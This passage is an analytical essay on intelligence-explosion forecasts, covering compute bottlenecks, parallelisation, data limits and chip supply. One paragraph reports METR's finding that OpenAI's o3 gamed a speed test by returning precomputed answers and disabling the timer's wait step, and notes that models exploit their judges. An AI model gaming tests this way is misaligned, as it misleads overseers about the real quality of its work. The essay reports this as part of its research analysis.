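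In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors compared the number of researchers in various fields with their progress. Each researcher typically achieved less as the field matured. The best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Genewein and colleagues cite the economists' estimate that keeping up this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If the increase took 45 years, the number of researchers had to grow by nearly 7 per cent a year to keep progress steady.

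Research effort in AI has grown much faster than that. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. But they roughly estimate that research effort has grown about threefold a year, which means an 18-fold rise in just over two and a half years.

Even if ideas get harder to find, progress can accelerate as long as AI adds research effort fast enough to compensate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and that each unit of progress has taken more effort than the last (cited in Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*). Forethought also allows for rising difficulty, but concludes that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is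 growing, which could be true even if Garicano and Imas are right.

Genewein and colleagues respond to Bloom's figures by arguing that AI researchers are far easier to multiply than people. A company might run 20 times as many copies within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, after about 15 months 18 times as many AI researchers would cost no more than the original number. But part of that growth comes from higher spending, and with better chips and algorithms alone, the same increase would take about two years.

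Overcoming diminishing returns in AI research is harder than the comparison with Moore's law suggests. Chips kept improving for decades with an 18-fold increase in researchers, but at the recent pace, AI research effort would grow that much in only two and a half years. The AI workforce would have to keep multiplying. Genewein and colleagues still think rising difficulty may slow progress only slightly, but they limit this argument to the thinking part of research, since AI researchers would also have to run experiments.

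### How far thinking can replace computing power

More thought can partly make up for fewer chips. Researchers who choose and design their experiments carefully learn more from each one. But if an idea works only in a large model, someone eventually has to train a large model to find out. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, in this formula:

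output = (w × compute^s + (1 − w) × labour^s)^(1/s), where s = 1 − 1/σ

Here w is the weight of experimental compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one.

Suppose both have equal weight, experimental compute stays at 1, and research labour rises from 1 to 10. If σ is 0.5, then s is −1 and:

output = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

More labour can only shrink the second fraction towards zero, so output never exceeds 2. If σ is 2, then s is 0.5 and:

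output = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √10)^2 ≈ 4.3

In this case output has no ceiling. The gap widens quickly as the company adds labour:

| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

Greenblatt uses the middle case, in which the formula becomes a product of powers, to estimate how much AI speeds up research. Output has no ceiling in this case either, although each tenfold increase in labour only about triples output.

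Output has a ceiling whenever σ is below one, but the ceiling may be too high to matter. With equal weights and σ at 0.9, it is 512 times the starting output. Evidence that labour and compute are complements is therefore not enough to show that a shortage of chips would soon limit automated research, because that depends heavily on how far σ is below one.

### What four companies' spending suggests

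Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They first worked out that, if the supply of chips is fixed and σ is below one, an explosion can happen only if a constant staff of human researchers could also have set one off, which they find fairly implausible. If σ is above one, an explosion can happen with the same fixed supply if the returns to research are high enough. They cite a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which found that returns could be that high but that the evidence was mixed.

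Whitfill and Wu then collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. As compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily use it in place of researchers will buy much more of it per researcher. σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute.

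The first model uses raw computing power as its measure of compute and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The second measures compute by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

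The same spending can support both results. Suppose a company's staff triples, its research compute and its largest training runs both grow 300-fold, and compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. Compute per researcher has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is 2. But a full-size experiment now costs 30 times as much relative to a researcher's wage, and the company can run only a third as many per researcher, so σ is about 0.3 when measured in full-size experiments.

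Each model has a serious weakness. If the first were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its estimate, but it did. The second depends on how much compute each company used for research. Whitfill and Wu had no record of this, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant.

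The first estimate also depends on the choice of data and method. It stayed above two when Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind's data or left out 2024, but fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards. It fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, and a value that low would make labour and compute weak complements instead of strong substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

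### How companies divide their computing

AI companies use most of their research computing for work other than the final training of the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. Epoch AI based these figures on reports of OpenAI's total spending and its own estimates of what the released models cost to train, excluding preparatory trial runs.

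This split looks very different from the ratio that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending listed $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for research compute, but Epoch AI finds it unclear what the categories mean. If the first category includes experiments, research used up to nine times as much computing as final training runs, instead of a third as much. An error that was the same for every company and year would have little effect on Whitfill and Wu's estimates, because their method depends only on changes. But if companies have gradually moved computing from training to experiments, both estimates could be wrong.

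The split also limits what a company could gain by reallocating its chips. If 90 per cent of its research computing already goes to experiments and related work, giving up final training runs would increase the computing available for that work by only 11 per cent. To run many more experiments, the company would have to divert chips from serving customers or buy more. Companies are buying more, so a fixed supply is a simplifying assumption. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

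Running AI researchers may take much less computing than testing their ideas. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company would use 35 per cent of its computing for research experiments and only 5 to 10 per cent for running the AIs that do the research. On those figures, the company could double its AI workforce with relatively little extra computing, but doubling its experiments to match would take 3.5 to seven times as much.

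### Whether small experiments are enough

The two models differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how large an experiment has to be. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing in 2024 as on final training runs, so researchers can't have tested many ideas at full size. If a run a thousandth of the size is informative enough, the same money would buy up to 9,000 of them.

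Whitfill and Wu include this in their second model as a multiplier on the number of experiments. A constant multiplier doesn't affect whether an explosion can happen. But if AI researchers learned to predict the behaviour of large models from smaller and smaller runs, the multiplier would keep rising, and the same chips could run a growing number of useful experiments. Getting better at learning from each run would then help far more than adding researchers of the same skill.

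However, some improvements barely show in small runs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and co-authors estimated that pretraining algorithms had improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. Over five years, these rates compound to gains of about eightfold and nearly 100-fold. A company that ran all its tests on small models would have missed most of the benefit, or would have had to infer it from how results changed with model size.

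This is a stronger argument for large experiments than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, because it is based on how the methods perform rather than on an assumption about budgets. But it applies mainly to pretraining. Many improvements to the programs that run a model, or to the software around an agent, need no new training run.

### Steps that cannot run at the same time

Even unlimited chips would not let a company do everything at once. Trammell (2026) contrasts research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Doubling the number of workers and machines can at least double the output of goods, because the additional ones can repeat the same work. But if two research teams do the same work, they produce only one discovery. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different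 useful parts and then combine the results.

Trammell's example is doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools allow researchers to use at the same time. Standard growth models include only the effort available, so in those models enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast.

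Progress after automation depends on how fast these tools improve. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard prediction holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

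Trammell sees two obstacles to doing AI research in parallel. One is coordination, since a million AI researchers need a million different things to do and a way to learn from each other's results. He expects a large one-off improvement when machines replace people, because copies are much easier to coordinate. The other obstacle is that some calculations in training have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten a single experiment.

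Suppose an improvement takes ten experiments in a row. Each runs for three days, and people need four days after each one to study the result and plan the next, so the project takes 70 days. AI researchers that did all the thinking instantly would still need 30 days, making them only 2.3 times as fast. Smaller experiments save waiting time as well as chips. If experiments lasting three hours were informative enough, the AI researchers would finish in 30 hours.

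New models also take time to train. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* argues that every feedback loop in AI development has some delay, which is shortest for software and probably longest for making chips. Better algorithms can either shorten a training run or produce a better model in the same time. If efficiency rises fourfold, a company can train the same model in 25 days instead of 100, or train a better one in another 100 days.

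*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the time each round of AI improvement takes matters more than most models assume. If each round doubles AI's capability and takes three months, capability grows 16-fold every year, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate stays constant. Capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the time per round falls rapidly towards zero. A minimum training time of even a few days would rule that out, though progress could still be very fast.

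*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues the other side with a thought experiment about a company that has the same total compute as today's AI companies but fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many more researchers, working much faster, to make much more. The comparison is useful because it does not depend on an estimate of σ. But the two cases may not be symmetrical, because today's methods have adapted to today's mix of people, chips and time. A sudden loss of researchers and time could slow progress more than an equally sudden gain would speed it up.

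Trammell does not claim that waiting will prevent or even delay an explosion. His argument concerns the number of AI researchers and leaves out the possibility that each one becomes more intelligent. Developers could also make copies that think more differently from each other than people do, although today's copies differ much less. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model faster. Researchers could then see at what size extra agents start to duplicate work, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools.

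### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam brings several of these limits together. He expects AI to keep improving far faster than nearly any other technology. But he calculates from Cunningham and colleagues' model that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

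Cunningham and colleagues estimate a much smaller gap, with a gain of 9 per cent per index point where 15 per cent is needed. Two changes to their assumptions would make the gap as large as Naam's. Counting labour as only a third of research effort makes it about fivefold, and also halving the return to research makes it about tenfold. Neither change is unreasonable, but the data do not establish either.

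Naam's most striking evidence is in a sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher had grown 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran had grown only 1.6-fold. On average, each doubling of tokens went with about 7 per cent more experiments. One would expect this if AI activity were a poor measure of useful work, but also if the AI were useful and the company had too few chips for more experiments. A count of experiments also leaves out any improvement in how well researchers chose them.

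The sequel also argues that adding agents mainly solves problems faster and does much less to make harder problems solvable. Naam compares experiments on groups of agents with the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion, and finds that the measured gains flatten out far sooner than the models assume. He extends the curves to a billion agents, far beyond what the experiments can support. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He thinks AI is helping to improve itself but does not expect a fast takeoff.

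Naam also doubts that AI is as good at research as benchmarks suggest. His November comparison of forecasts with company data implies that AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on internal tasks that take people about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He considers the objection that some of these tasks may be impossible. If 15 per cent were, an AI would have to succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall, so its measured horizon would be very short even if it handled most real work well.

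Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of AI progress accelerating. That argument is weaker now, because in November METR found a probable acceleration at Anthropic. Naam objects that Anthropic made METR remove the most persuasive evidence, but the scores Anthropic published also rose faster than before.

Patel, whom Smith quotes, replies instead that AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years in fields where a computer can check the answers and AI can practise thousands of times. He thinks AI research is similar enough to follow the same path, and that today's AI already works about ten times as fast as people. If he is right, weak results on OpenAI's tasks in 2026 would be a poor predictor of results in 2028. But his comparison is more convincing for the thinking in AI research than for the experiments, because experiments can require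 a three-month training run and mathematical proofs do not.

Naam's estimate also describes a loop in which AI only assists people. He is right that full automation would not remove diminishing returns, but it would strengthen the loop, because more efficient software could then run more AI researchers on the same chips. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour and a return to research of one, the loop would reach 55 per cent of the threshold. With a return of two, it would pass it. These figures leave out any increase in the AI researchers' intelligence, but they also assume that σ is one. If labour and compute are complements, each further increase in the workforce would help less, and the loop would weaken as it ran.

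Smith, who published both of Naam's essays on his blog, is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen and doubts that the answer matters much in practice. In his introduction to Naam's September essay, he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects soon and the AI of 2040 to look "godlike", with or without an explosion. Diminishing returns could keep the loop below the threshold for years while growing budgets and human researchers took AI past the human level.

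## From automated AI research to every other field

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which outperforms the best human AI researchers, could still be a mediocre lawyer and plan clinical trials badly. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would have to beat top experts in virtually every intellectual field. Many people who expect superintelligence soon think getting from SAR to TED-AI requires more AI research, which a SAR would do quickly. Others think that step depends largely on data, judgements and experiments from outside AI research, which a SAR could do much less to speed up.

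### One more research problem

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the usual reasoning that a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI, and so soon has a TED-AI or a superintelligence. Patel likewise expects automated research to produce so much progress in one year that AI soon matches the best human experts in every field. To build an AI that is expert in law, for example, a SAR would need to know how to train a system that learns law, but it would not need to know any law itself. People already use much the same training methods for law as for programming.

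Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, tried to put numbers on the later steps. They guessed that with a fixed supply of chips, the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to ASI, would take human researchers 95 years without AI's help. AI would speed up the work 250-fold at the start of the step:

95 years / 250 ≈ 4.6 months

According to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, one component of the 95 years was extending AI's abilities from AI research to all intellectual tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this jump was about half as large as the one from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher, which they put at 19 years. If a jump half as large takes half the time, people would need nine and a half years to make it, and AI would need two weeks.

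These guesses were extremely uncertain. The 80 per cent interval for the last step ran from 2.4 to a million years of human research, or from three and a half days to 4,000 years at 250 times human speed. On AXRP, Lifland called the estimates of how long humans alone would take the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

Dividing by 250 also assumes that AI speeds up all of the work equally. Suppose a tenth of the 95 years consists of collecting records or waiting for results, and AI can't shorten that part:

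85.5 / 250 + 9.5 ≈ 9.8 years

If the share is one per cent, the step takes about 16 months. So the disagreement about whether SAR leads quickly to superintelligence is largely about the size of this small share, which nobody has measured.

In the AI Futures Project's newer model, AI counts as TED-AI once its skill at AI research exceeds a SAR's by a certain amount, so a system gets better at medicine by getting better at AI research. The model also assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. In the project's December 2025 update, Lifland thought that modelling data separately would probably lengthen the forecast a bit, at least where developers can't rely fully on synthetic data. Most of Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations from November 2026 stop at SAR, so their forecast for TED-AI depends heavily on this part of the model.

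### The case for an outside limit

Tadepalli thinks the step from SAR to TED-AI is the most important point of disagreement about superintelligence. People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate AI research, but expect progress in other fields to be held up by the need for data from those fields. Tadepalli correctly notes that METR's study of Anthropic covered only AI research, and argues that it therefore gives these people no reason to change their minds about this step. He finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he has not studied it enough to take a side. Even if the bottleneck exists, reaching SAR earlier would let work on the next step begin sooner.

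In the online discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one commenter argued that dependence on narrow data sets could delay the first superhuman coder but would not slow later progress. That would be true if automated researchers could produce whatever data they needed, but this is disputed.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. This second claim could be true even if a TED-AI arrived early,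 because employers might be slow to adopt it. The chasm is a more direct objection to an early TED-AI, which would have to be good at open-ended work.

### Narrow and broad capability

The gap between AI's ability in AI research and its ability in other fields could widen even as AI research accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms can raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. Algorithmic progress can therefore keep accelerating no matter how slowly AI improves at everything else.

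Broad capability accelerates too only if enough of the algorithmic progress reaches it. The "pass-through" is the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The condition is:

total elasticity of the research loop + elasticity of the pass-through > 1

The second term is the percentage change in the pass-through itself for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency. Suppose the research loop has a total elasticity of 1.1, so algorithms accelerate, but the pass-through falls by 0.3 per cent each time. The sum is 0.8, and broad capability slows down:

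| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency (start = 1) | Pass-through (start = 1) | Growth rate of broad capability (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.26 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.00 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Progress in AI research could carry over less to other fields if larger versions of today's systems surpassed people at improving algorithms but lacked the data to surpass them elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration might bring solutions to old mathematical puzzles and new materials from computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields hardly sped up.

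When they treat capability as a single quantity, their best guess is that the pass-through stays about constant, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen steadily with each multiplication of training compute. But the index over-represents checkable tasks, so it is poor evidence about broad capability.

The two kinds of capability are also less separate than they are in the model. Mathematics and most programming fall in between, and progress in narrow areas may carry over to other fields. For example, an AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating its parameters while in use. AI would then need much less data to learn any other field. The case for a quick step from SAR to TED-AI depends heavily on a discovery of this kind.

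### The supply of human text

Current methods need a great deal of data. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock of usable public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens. If trends continued, developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. In the study's 2022 version, they had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They moved the date later partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be good training material and models can train on the same text several times with little loss in performance.

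The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Doubling that amount three times would give 288 trillion, close to the whole estimated stock.

How the text is spread across fields matters more for TED-AI than the total amount. The web holds enormous amounts of code, often with tests and discussions of what went wrong. It has far fewer records of how a surgeon decided to stop an operation or how a manager settled a dispute. Experts leave much of what they know unwritten, and hospitals and companies keep many of their records private.

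Researchers also disagree about how much progress depends on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Anson Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data. If so, a data shortage need not stop progress. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the pretraining text probably gives a one-time gain. Material for later training, such as tasks for reinforcement learning, is easier to keep producing, and AI could help design it.

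### Training on generated data

AI can write unlimited text, but training models on it carelessly makes them worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

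A simpler example shows part of the mechanism. Measure the heights of 100 people, fit a bell curve to them, draw 100 imaginary people from the curve, and fit a new curve to those. The variance of a sample around its own average is slightly too low, by 1 per cent on average for a sample of 100. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is:

0.99^100 ≈ 37 per cent of the original

The very tall and very short disappear first. In the same way, a language model first loses rare facts and unusual ways of writing, which are often what an expert needs.

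Developers can avoid much of this by keeping the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out the error exactly for a simple statistical model. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If generated data are added to everything that came before, the error after ten generations is at most:

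1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55 times the original

When the old data is kept, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its original level, however long the process continues. This prevents collapse but does not teach a model anything new.

Generated data need information from outside the model to improve it. A developer can have a model write a hundred solutions to a problem and train it only on those that pass a check. Each round then adds the checker's information about which solutions work. A simulator also adds information, by computing the results of an action. Genewein and colleagues think that data from agents acting in simulations and the real world may help developers overcome the shortage of text relatively smoothly.

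A million agents working for one day each would accumulate about 2,700 years of experience. But adding agents helps most in fields where results come back quickly. An agent that drafts a contract may not find out for years whether the contract holds up in court, and running a million agents would not shorten that wait.

### Judging work above the human level

A source of experience is useful only if there is a way to tell good results from bad ones. Chen and colleagues rank ways of doing this by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided evaluation of its own work at the bottom. They find that self-improvement is stronger where the check is more reliable. Training on a model's own output works in mathematics and programming, but the results degrade in fields without checkable answers.

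A proof checker is as reliable on proofs that no mathematician can follow as it is on a student's homework, so developers can keep using it to train a system that has passed the human level. They can't rely on human graders in the same way, because once an AI's legal or political advice is better than the grader's own, the grader may reward whatever sounds most convincing.

An AI judge trained on human preferences has the same weakness. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large model stand in for people's true preferences, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then used those judges to select a language model's best answers. The true score followed this formula:

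true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls back to zero when d is 10, while the judge's score keeps rising. Larger judges allowed more improvement before the decline, so better judges help, but they have to improve along with the system they train.

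Even automatic tests fail if an AI finds a flaw in them. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR describes asking OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The model wrote code that found the correct answer the grading program had already calculated, returned it, and switched off the step that made the timer wait for the work to finish. The test recorded an excellent result, but the program was no faster. Chen and colleagues report that models trained on their own judgements similarly exploit their judges, and that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit.

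Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested training tasks that partly avoid the need for a judge. An AI could predict an experiment's result before researchers run it. Or developers could train it only on data more than six months old and ask it to pick out the most promising breakthroughs since then. This would work in other fields too, since courts have decided millions of cases and companies have finished thousands of drug trials. But these records show only what followed from choices people made, so they can't show whether a strategy no lawyer has tried would have won.

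Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that even the step from coding to research would require a scientific advance, such as a way for AI to learn from tasks without clear right answers. They thought people would need about two to 15 years to make such an advance. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) might make it much faster, but by definition would exist only after that step. Work in politics or management may also be harder to judge than AI research.

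### What thinking can't hurry

In fields that depend on physical experiments, testing can take far longer than design, as it did for Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled the vaccine's design two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, the large trial began on 27 July, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and authorisation.

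Better planning might have saved more time by speeding up manufacturing and early tests, or by finding volunteers sooner. In the large trial, about 30,000 people received two injections of vaccine or placebo 28 days apart, and the researchers then had to wait for some of them to catch the virus. The final analysis used 196 cases, 11 of them in the vaccinated group. With twice as many volunteers, the cases would have come in about twice as fast, but adding volunteers depends more on money and clinics than on thinking.

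Other delays could not shrink in this way. The doses still had to be 28 days apart, and regulators wanted at least half of the volunteers observed for two months after the second dose. Greater intelligence could not remove these delays, which totaled about three months, unless regulators accepted weaker evidence or had an early measurement that reliably predicted the outcome. Regulators later approved updated Covid-19 vaccines largely on antibody levels, but they could trust that measurement because of the earlier trials.

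For most drugs, better thinking would help most by reducing failures. The industry group BIO (2021) found that drugs entering human trials between 2011 and 2020 had only a 7.9 per cent chance of approval, and that the successful ones took 10.5 years on average. Only 29 per cent passed the second phase of trials, which is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. If AI chose drugs so well that 58 per cent passed, the overall success rate would double and companies would need half as many candidates for each approved drug. Each successful drug would still take years.

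These delays limit what a superhuman AI could achieve more than they prevent one from existing. TED-AI has to beat experts only at the intellectual part of the work, such as choosing a drug and designing its trial, and experts face the same delays. Experiments matter for reaching TED-AI because experts acquire much of their judgement from them. A chemist's sense of which molecules will fail comes from years of failures, many of them unpublished. If AI learns efficiently enough, the existing records may be sufficient. Otherwise, some of its training will be limited by how fast biological experiments can run.

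### Whether checkable skills carry over

The most encouraging evidence from 2026 comes from AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by human AI researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude was leading more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research work by August, up from under 1 per cent in February. A choice of experiment is harder to check than code, so these figures suggest that judgement can improve along with checkable skills. But they come from the field in which AI companies have the most expertise and data, and the strongest incentive to train their models.

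The results are weaker elsewhere, and they vary even within programming. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given eight to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine language models and seven language pairs. When the models revised drafts, they mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less to make the translation faithful to the original. They tended to shift the text towards their own style instead of fixing its mistakes, though a reader who saw only the revised version might well think it was better.

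METR's and Epoch AI's tests provide similar evidence, since models that did very well on checkable problems failed to design useful evaluations or meet the standard for an employee. But none of these tests isolates the effect of training on checkable tasks. To do that, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on different amounts of checkable tasks and compare them on open-ended work that neither had practised.

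A gap between fields can also mean a delay instead of a barrier. METR's time horizons for software, for example, are 40 to 100 times longer than those for screen work, a difference of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both kept doubling every 3.6 months, screen work would trail software by 19 to 24 months, and the ratio between them would stay the same. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's chasm would slow the step to TED-AI much more if open-ended skills were doubling more slowly, because the delay would then grow every year.

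## Chips, electricity, money and political limits

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Growth like that depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, and governments can restrict it.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined how long the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Electricity set the tightest limit. A run of that size would need around six gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. Chip production would limit training to about 50,000 times GPT-4's compute, and delays in passing data through the network would limit it to about a million times. Epoch AI left open whether companies would spend the necessary hundreds of billions of dollars.

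### Chips, packaging and memory

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would give the same processing speed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier.

Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after sixfold growth in 2023. If that rate holds, growth in the total will slow towards it. If sales came to 13.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach 83 million in 2027, and the total will be about 137 million by the end of that year. The *Compute Forecast* published with AI 2027 predicted 100 million by then, so supply is on course to be slightly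 ahead of a forecast by people who expected very fast progress.

Processors for large models must be mounted beside stacks of fast memory, on a base crossed by very fine wires. The 2024 study predicted that this step, called advanced packaging, and the supply of memory would limit chip production, which it estimated could grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. AI 2027 assumed that better designs would make the average chip 1.35 times as powerful each year. On that assumption, 2.5-fold annual growth in capacity implies that the number of chips is rising by about 85 per cent a year, near the top of the study's range.

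Memory now accounts for 63 per cent of AI chips' component costs, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This could be because memory is scarce, or only because designers are putting more of it in each chip. Either way, supply is still expanding. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the second, though Broadcom may have obtained packaging and memory that other designers wanted.

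Spending plans suggest that growth will continue through 2027 at a slightly lower rate. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analyst firm TrendForce that nine large cloud companies will raise their capital spending by 60 per cent that year. If each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing than the year before, the companies would buy about 2.1 times as much new capacity as in 2026.

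### Moving data

Fast arithmetic is wasted if data arrive too slowly. To generate a token, a chip must read all the model's active parameters from memory. With few users, it performs only one or two operations per byte it reads, although its designers built it for 200 to 300, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, published by an investment firm. The imbalance is growing. Between Nvidia's A100 and Rubin chips, low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times as fast, but reading from memory became only 11 times as fast.

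Suppose a group of chips can read 8,000 gigabytes a second and a model's active parameters take up 100 gigabytes. One user can then get at most 80 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is, because each token requires a pass through the parameters. With a hundred users, each pass can produce a token for every user, for a total of up to 8,000 tokens a second. But the chips must also read a separate record of each user's session so far. If the users are agents with long contexts and each record takes up 10 gigabytes, the chips must read 1,100 gigabytes per pass, and the hundred agents together get only about 730 tokens a second.

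Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts shortages mainly in long-context agent work. It also predicts that access to the strongest models will become more expensive and that everyday users will move to smaller ones.

Large training runs have a similar problem with the links between chips, because the chips have to combine their results after every step. If a step takes ten seconds of calculation and one second of communication, using ten times as many chips might cut the calculation to one second but leave the communication time unchanged. The step would then take two seconds instead of 11, making it only 5.5 times as fast. *Compute Can't Handle the Truth* (Jung, 2025) says that communication between chips often takes up most of the running time. Jung's company, Panmnesia, develops hardware for connecting chips, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. So far, these limits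 have made growth more expensive without stopping it, and the world's capacity to run agents has recently grown faster than its capacity for arithmetic.

### Electricity

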